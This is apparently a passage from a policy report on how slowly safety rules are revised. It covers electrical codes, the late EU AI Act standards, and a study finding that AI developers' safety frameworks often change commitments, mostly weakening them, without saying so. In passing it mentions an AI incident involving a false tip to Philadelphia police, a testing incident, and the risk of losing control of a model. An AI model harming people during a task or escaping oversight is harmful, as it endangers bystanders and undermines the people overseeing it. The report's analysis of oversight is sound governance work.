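Minnesota, which has an electrical board, was fairly quick. Its committee met to review the 2026 edition on 25 September 2025 (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2025) and was finishing its cost analysis in January 2026 (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2026). The edition took effect on 17 August, so the legal steps after the technical review took about seven months. In Connecticut, a legislative committee once sent the state's proposed building and fire codes back for more information, which delayed them until October 2018, according to NEMA's *Adoption of the National Electrical Code by State or Local Jurisdiction*.

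### How long formal standards take to write and how long they last

International standards take about as long to write as an edition of the electrical code. ANSI's *ISO New work items* (2026) lists planned development times of 24 months for a specification on human resource metrics and 36 months for a method of measuring ethylene oxide residues in spices. These are targets for new documents, and real projects can overrun them. If a standard were reviewed every five years, the next review would come an average of 30 months after a new finding. If the revision then took 24 to 36 months, the total would be 54 to 66 months before anyone had adopted the new text.

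Other bodies allow longer intervals. American national standards come up for review after five years, but according to the American Nuclear Society, a committee can ask ANSI for a three-year extension and then a two-year one, up to a limit of ten years. IEEE gives all its standards a ten-year life, though a committee may revise one at any time. If a committee waited ten years, the average wait for the cut-off alone would be 60 months. A shorter cycle would help a lot in that case, unlike with the electrical code.

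*Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, an exploratory study of a large database of standards, found that survival rates varied by country and with how dynamically the technology was developing. This is a reason for a committee to set revision intervals by subject instead of using one interval for all its standards.

### The late European standards for the AI Act

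The European standards for the AI Act are the best recent example of a long P. They cover high-risk AI systems, such as AI used as a safety component in a product, but not frontier models as such. Once the EU lists one of these standards in its Official Journal, following it brings the same legal presumption as following a listed device standard.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission extended it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that has since been updated, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives it as August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates. Euronews (2025) reported in April 2025 that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

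Only one had reached the Official Journal by late October 2026. This is EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard published in support of the Act. Its history shows where the time went:

| Date | Step | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards | 0 |
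| 14 October 2025 | Working group agrees on a draft | 29 |
| 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry closes | 32 |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal approval stage closes | 37 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | EU cites it in the Official Journal | 41 |

ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gives the dates of the draft and the enquiry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the approval stage, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the last two dates. Of the 41 months, 29 passed before the committee had an agreed draft and the formal stages took the other 12, though the committee may not have started on this standard as soon as the request arrived.

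The risk management standard is further behind. *AI Risk Management* (2026), an entry from the German standards body DIN, records that work on it began in April 2024, the first public draft appeared 26 months later, and Germany's public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026.

The presentation to the Council attributes the delays to technical complexity, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the law calls for standards in areas where there is no state of the art. Shorter ballots would not fix that problem. Delays also occur outside AI. Smith points out that Europe's cement standard has been under revision for more than ten years.

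### What CEN and CENELEC did to save time

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened. On 30 September they postponed any new AI project that the Commission had not asked for, until the committee had dealt with the comments on the requested standards. In mid-October they added two more measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary:

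- A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see them for final comments before the public enquiry.
- If the vote at the public enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without the Formal Vote that normally follows. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

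The first measure addressed writing, the longest stage. The second could save only part of the 12 months that EN 18286 spent in the formal stages. The boards wanted the standards available by the end of 2026, but all except EN 18286 were still in development when the Parliament's researchers updated their briefing on 21 October.

Several people central to the work opposed the measures, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that committee members warned the fast track could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The committee's chair then drew up an implementation plan that took the concerns into account.

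### The digital omnibus

The EU eventually postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before then, on 27 July. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The reasons given in its preamble include the late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

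A US state that is slow to adopt the new electrical code can keep enforcing the old one, but the EU had no earlier standards to fall back on. If it had kept the date, companies would have had legal duties but no agreed way to show that they had met them, so the late standards delayed the law too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the duties themselves demand too much, and argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

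Drafting of standards for general-purpose models has not begun. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any and instead pointed companies to its code of practice, which doesn't give the same legal presumption. If the Commission made a request now and the first standard also took 41 months, it would arrive in spring 2030.

### The delays compared

The table shows the totals the formula gives for these values and their equivalents in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the trend of 14 points a year.

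| Route | Wait (T/2 or D) | Drafting (P) | Adoption (A) | Total months | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical code, median state | 18 | 24 | 39 | 81 | 95 |
| Electrical code on a yearly cycle, median state | 6 | 24 | 39 | 69 | 81 |
| Electrical code, Massachusetts | 18 | 24 | 7 | 49 | 57 |
| Interim amendment, median state | 0 | 6 | 39 | 45 | 53 |
| First EU standard for the AI Act | not counted | 41 | 14 | 55 | 64 |
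| Developer's yearly framework review | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Developer's own rules after an incident | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Some of these values are rough. The estimate for the interim amendment is based on the six months NFPA needed after the Station nightclub fire and on the assumption that states adopt an amendment as slowly as they adopt an edition, though a state could act faster in an emergency. For the EU standard, adoption runs from publication in the Official Journal to December 2027, when the first postponed duties apply. The developer's one month for drafting is about what Anthropic needed in summer 2026 to write new rules for cybersecurity tests, and the three months for detection are how long Anthropic took to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

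The delay is 32 months shorter in Massachusetts than in the median state, while a yearly cycle shortens it by 12 months. An interim amendment removes the wait for the cut-off and most of the drafting, but more than half of the original delay remains in the median state because the amendment doesn't speed up adoption.

When an AI developer changes its own rules, drafting is short and adoption takes almost no time, so the wait for the next review makes up six of the seven months. Quarterly reviews would reduce the total to two and a half months. Shorter review cycles are therefore worthwhile for company frameworks but would achieve little for a standard that states or countries have to adopt one by one.

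The conversion into index points treats every requirement as if it became outdated at the same rate, although reporting duties usually last longer than particular tests.

It also assumes that nobody changes anything until the law makes them. Many companies follow a new edition early because their customers expect it or they know it will soon be mandatory. But a new electrical rule reaches most existing houses only when someone renovates them, so practice can lag behind the law by decades.

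Finally, the trend may not hold for seven years. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points more than GPT-5 had 15 months earlier, a gain of about 19 points a year. At that rate, scores would rise about 130 points in 81 months instead of 95.

### The cost of faster drafting

Drafting time allows for consultation and testing. Under the European fast track, CEN and CENELEC saved time on the first version of a standard partly by leaving work for the second. The first version could be published with a flaw that someone had already found during the public enquiry. Companies would build their systems to that text and might have to change them again when the next version came out.

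Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time the shortcut saves and how long a mistake would last. Suppose that hurrying a change saves S months and raises the chance of a serious mistake by e, and that correcting a mistake takes R months. If a wrong rule does as much harm as a missing one, the shortcut is worth taking as long as

e < S / R

In the median state, an interim amendment takes effect 36 months sooner than an ordinary change to the electrical code, and correcting a mistake through the ordinary process would take 81 months. The interim amendment would therefore be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of a serious mistake by up to 44 percentage points. Skipping a three-month ballot would be worthwhile only if it raised that chance by less than 4 points. An emergency procedure can thus justify a considerable risk of error, but cutting a few months from routine drafting usually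 can't, unless the ballots it removes hardly ever reveal mistakes.

Nobody seems to have measured how often hurried amendments contain errors. The warnings about the European fast track were predictions, and it is too early to check them against even one published standard. In one case, NFPA's emergency rules for nightclubs, speed did no obvious harm, and the rules later became permanent. Rules that go through the full process can also contain mistakes, as the ground-fault rule for air conditioners did.

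NFPA could produce better evidence from its own records by counting how many interim amendments its committees confirmed, altered or dropped in the next edition, and comparing that with what happened to ordinary changes from the same years. The comparison would need care, because committees use the emergency procedure for unusual problems and may be reluctant to admit that they got an amendment wrong.

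## Whether revisions strengthen or weaken the rules, and who decides

An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework in about a month, and it can loosen rules as easily as tighten them. Frequent revision keeps a framework current only if the company doesn't also use it to drop commitments that have become inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge whether a company is doing this unless they can see what changed.

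### Silent revisions

A silent revision is a material change to a commitment that the developer does not identify in its account of the revision. To find out how common these are, Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with any changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that accompanied each revision. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

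A commitment is any statement that the company will or may follow some practice. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who has to act, or what the company discloses. Rewording that leaves a commitment's force the same is not material.

For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone. The account might identify the change and its direction (A), name only the commitment or the group it belongs to (P), or not mention it at all (S). The silent revision rate then has two forms:

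strict rate = (P + S) / (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to be AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 the company removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The announcement mentioned the capability levels as a group but not that this one had become vaguer, so the change counts as silent under the strict reading but not under the lenient one.

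In the eight of 12 pairs that came with an account from the company, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent under the strict reading and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The last column of the table shows how many of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Weakened |
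|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, April 2026 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
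| Naver, July 2026 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | – | – | 65% |

Longer accounts of a revision didn't mention a much larger share of its changes. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words, yet under the strict reading it left out two thirds of the changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to mention a larger share, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

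The 64% figure excludes the most transparent revisions. Anthropic has published redlines, copies of the text with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, and Zhu treats the silent revision rate for those five as zero. A check of one redline found five material changes, all marked. If only the changelog and version history had been available, two of those changes would have counted as silent under the strict reading.

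Companies also sometimes replaced a file without changing its version number. Most of these edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but one in March 2025 narrowed the scope of Meta's framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

### Which way the commitments moved

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A relocated commitment now appears only in another of the company's documents or among non-binding recommendations.

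The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of them count as strengthening, the share of changes that weakened something falls to about 48%. That assumption is generous to the companies, since a new sentence saying that a company "may" do something also counts as a commitment. But under the coding rules, a change that strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another counts as a weakening. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%. A simple count also gives the loss of a minor procedure the same weight as the loss of a promise to stop.

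Some of the weakened commitments were about keeping the framework current. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both require a yearly review, so a legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to promise fewer reviews. Naver dropped its quarterly assessments and its sixfold trigger in July 2026.

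Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about equally likely to mention the general area of either kind of change, but more likely to give the details when they strengthened a commitment. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since the people who write changelogs may be keener on the parts they added.

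Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also found weakened commitments. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points as a result:

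- xAI had committed to outside testing of its safeguards. Its August 2025 version said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications.
- xAI's promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify".
- Google DeepMind had said that it would update its safety cases as it learned more. The new text said that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders could no longer tell who was responsible.

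Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text while improving what it does internally. They object that outsiders can't tell whether this has happened, because the companies didn't give clear reasons for these changes. Zhu used several of these examples to calibrate the coding, so the two studies overlap.

### How far to trust the count

The main weakness of the silent revision study is that no second human coded the data. Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputed cases. Claude models helped with the first pass and did the repeat codings used to check it. Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's policy was one of the documents coded.

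The coders agreed well on which changes were material and on their direction, but less on whether a company had announced them. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on that last question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

The lenient rate is particularly unstable. Re-examining the disputed codes lowered it from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate only fell from 67% to 64%. But the strict rate depends on how finely the coder divides the text, and it drops to 49% when the coder counts sections of a framework instead of single commitments. These figures suggest that a large share of material changes, probably around half or more, are hard to identify from what companies publish about them. Nobody has made a similar count for electrical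 or building codes, so it isn't clear whether AI developers are unusual.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

The largest and most controversial revision in the study was version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026. Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise that Anthropic would pause unilaterally if it couldn't meet that condition.

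Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if one company stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

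According to GovAI, Anthropic also thought the old policy created a bad incentive to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold, because such a finding could force the company to pause.

The old promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore didn't need the new policy to keep up with careless rivals. The main difference is that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would have had to argue for lowering them, whereas it now starts from weaker commitments and promises to do more if it has a clear lead or its competitors do more.

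In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi replied that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments it found reasonable. But he thought breaking a commitment openly was better than breaking it silently later or quietly changing the policy just before a release.

GovAI's reviewers moved from a rather negative view of Anthropic's revision to a more positive one. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also thought that, given its diagnosis, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. The reviewers had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they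 preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

Later events support both sides to some extent. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic can evidently pause without having promised to. However, a voluntary pause has no published end condition that outsiders could hold the company to. This pause also covers only release, whereas the old promise covered training too. In the essay that announced the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The February revision made Anthropic rely more on its willingness to do so.

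The revision also shows how a company can explain a change well and still leave much of it out. Stelling and colleagues compare it favourably with the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, because Anthropic published extensive reasons for dropping the pause. But by Zhu's count, 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent under the strict reading. The policy's changelog calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a post. Anthropic published no redline for it, though it has published one for every version since.

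### When loosening is legitimate

A framework that could only become stricter could not drop early rules that turned out to be mistakes, and a company that knew this would promise less at the start. The EPA's planned reviews of air pollution standards relaxed some limits and tightened others. So a high share of weakened commitments doesn't by itself prove bad faith, and the reason for each change matters more.

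The best reason to weaken a rule is new evidence about the risk. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that reached a certain level of ability to replicate and adapt without human help, because it had concluded that models at that level didn't need them. Outside experts can examine a claim like this and say whether they agree.

Difficulty is a weaker reason to relax a rule. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and says it will try to avoid making them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This sensible rule would be useful for a whole framework. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, has argued that the strictest security standards aren't currently possible. Nobody gains from a safeguard that can't exist. But under the original policy, being unable to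 build a required safeguard was a reason to stop, so finding it impossible didn't show that the commitment was mistaken.

The behaviour of competitors is the hardest reason to assess. A pause might remove some risk from the company's own models but add risk by letting less careful developers take the lead. Continuing is safer only if the added risk would be greater than the risk removed. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of either risk, and the company making the judgement earns money if it continues.

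Another danger is that companies loosen their rules in response to each other. Stelling and colleagues point out that when frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others. A company that loosens a rule because of competitors should at least name the conduct it is responding to and say what would make it restore the rule. Anthropic partly does this by promising to match competitors' overall risk reduction if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety. That condition will be hard to meet, because it fails if even one of them cannot make that case.

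The timing of a revision also matters. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against theft of its models, so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It published a redline of the change and argued that the weapons threat it had in mind was more likely to come from users who bypassed a model's safeguards than from theft. That may well be right, but a change so close to a release looks like weakening the standard to fit the model.

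A waiting period would help with this. A company could tighten a rule immediately but announce any loosening a month or two before relying on it, so that outsiders had time to object. The waiting period would need an exception for real emergencies, as in NFPA's procedure. It should also be short, because companies might hesitate to adopt a strict rule if they couldn't quickly undo it.

### Duties to explain a change

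SB 53 and the EU code both require companies to explain revisions. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed. Companies must also send each update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the code.

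California requires companies to explain a change publicly, but they can wait up to a month after making it and have to give only their reasons. The EU requires companies to explain sooner and to include how the text changed, but they have to inform only a regulator. A company can satisfy either duty with a general description, such as "we made our testing requirements more flexible", which gives some idea of how the framework changed but doesn't identify which tests were removed.

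Little evidence so far suggests that these duties have made revisions clearer. Zhu found a strict silent revision rate of 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. This is weak evidence, because the later group includes companies that had no earlier revision to compare. Zhu may also have examined the wrong documents. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so a change to its better-known policy might not trigger the duty in SB 53. The compliance framework has an itemised changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

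SB 53 also gives companies a reason to loosen their frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that expects to break a commitment can avoid the fine by rewriting the commitment first and publishing a justification afterwards. The law would be harder to get around if a weaker commitment took effect only once the company had published it. Anthropic's policy already comes close to this, since the company promises to publish each new version on or before the date it takes effect.

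### Listing every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Three entries for Anthropic's February 2026 revision might look like this:

| Old commitment | New commitment | Direction | What Anthropic's account said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a model fully after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of later improvements | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Weakened | Gave the new interval but didn't mention dropping the fourfold trigger |
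| Keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | None | Removed | Nothing |
| Plan audits of the security programme, including tests by recognised outside experts | More general wording in the compliance framework | Relocated | Nothing |

Anyone could read these entries in a minute, whereas finding the same changes without them means comparing two long documents line by line.

The work looks manageable. The eight revisions with an account averaged 49 material changes, and the largest had 86. The company's own staff wrote the changes and should know what they were. Zhu's reliability checks are also encouraging. The coders disagreed mainly about whether a company had announced a change, and a list would largely remove that question. They agreed much better on whether a change was material and whether it strengthened or weakened the rules, the two judgements a list requires.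 But the coders were all Claude models following the same instructions. A company's lawyers might read "material" more narrowly, and SB 53 doesn't define the term.

A redline would take less work than a list because software can produce one automatically, and it works well for small edits. The redline that Zhu checked had 15 marked passages, six of them purely editorial. Readers could find all five material changes, but the redline didn't show whether two of them strengthened or weakened the rules. A list is most useful for complete rewrites, where a redline would show most of the old text crossed out and most of the new text underlined, leaving readers to work out which new commitment replaced which old one.

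A company required to list its changes could hide one serious weakening among 80 small changes, so the list should put weakened and removed commitments first. More worryingly, companies may make fewer detailed promises to avoid embarrassing lists, since a company with vague commitments would have little to list. To prevent this, a regulator would need to set separate minimum requirements for what a framework contains.

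Publishing a list of changes doesn't stop a company from weakening a rule. Meta openly disclosed in its changelog that it had changed its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which is a weaker commitment.

Small changes can also add up over several revisions, even if a company lists every one. The FDA deals with a similar problem in medical devices by allowing comparisons only with the version it originally reviewed. AI developers could compare each new framework with their first one as well as the previous one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which could also include a comparison with the first version.

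Regulators could try this without a new law. The AI Office already receives every update from the companies that sign the EU code, so it could make the lists of changes itself and publish how many each company had left out.

### Who may change the rules

Disclosure matters most when the company that must follow a rule can also rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The Trust can't veto the changes. People outside the company have no formal role, whereas anyone can propose a change to the National Electrical Code and comment on the draft.

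Several other bodies have started or proposed to write rules for frontier AI, but most have said little about how they would revise them.

| Rules | Who can change them | Known revision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions in SB 53 | California's legislature | Yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology |
| White House accord | Not stated | None known |
| Proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not stated | None known |
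| UK AI Security Institute's best practice | The Institute | None known |
| Bills before Congress | Congress, if they pass | None known |

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and legislators dropped a proposal to let the Attorney General change one by regulation. This protects the law from an official who wants to loosen it quietly. It also keeps the 10²⁶ threshold in place until the legislature passes another bill, even if the department recommends a lower number every year. Legislators could have divided the power, for example by letting an agency lower the threshold within stated limits but leaving any increase to themselves. Developers would object that such a rule favours regulation, though they would know in advance how far the agency could lower the threshold.

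The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, contained four commitments without deadlines. In December the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan lists. By 31 December each company should have a team to monitor model safety, an outside auditor, and a published roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

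The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. No known rule governs revisions to the accord or the internal standards. Each company could therefore meet the January deadline and then weaken its standards in February. The auditors could provide a check on this if their contracts required them to report changes to the standards as well as compliance with the current text.

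Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't get enough support in the administration.

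The three companies' model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA generally has to file rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that publishes them for comment and can reject them. The AI body would reportedly have no government oversight, so it would lack the part of the model that matters most for revision. A shared body would still make it harder for one company to weaken a rule alone, but if all three found the same rule inconvenient, nobody outside could stop them from changing it.

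The UK AI Security Institute published its statement on best practice for developers in October 2026, after its own testing incident. It doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than a developer to loosen its advice, and it can update the advice without a vote. However, it can't make companies follow the advice, and it has no known schedule or trigger for revising it. The Institute's delay in reconsidering open internet access is a good argument for having one.

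The newsletter Transformer describes three major federal bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave little federal text to revise. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The approval criteria would be the most important thing to keep current, but there is no known rule for how or when the regulator would revise them.

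The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the recent trend continued, the best models would gain about 21 points on Epoch AI's index in that time. Any technical details written into the statute could be out of date before they first applied, so the regulator would need the power to update them from the beginning. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own standards if a future federal regulator loosened the federal ones.
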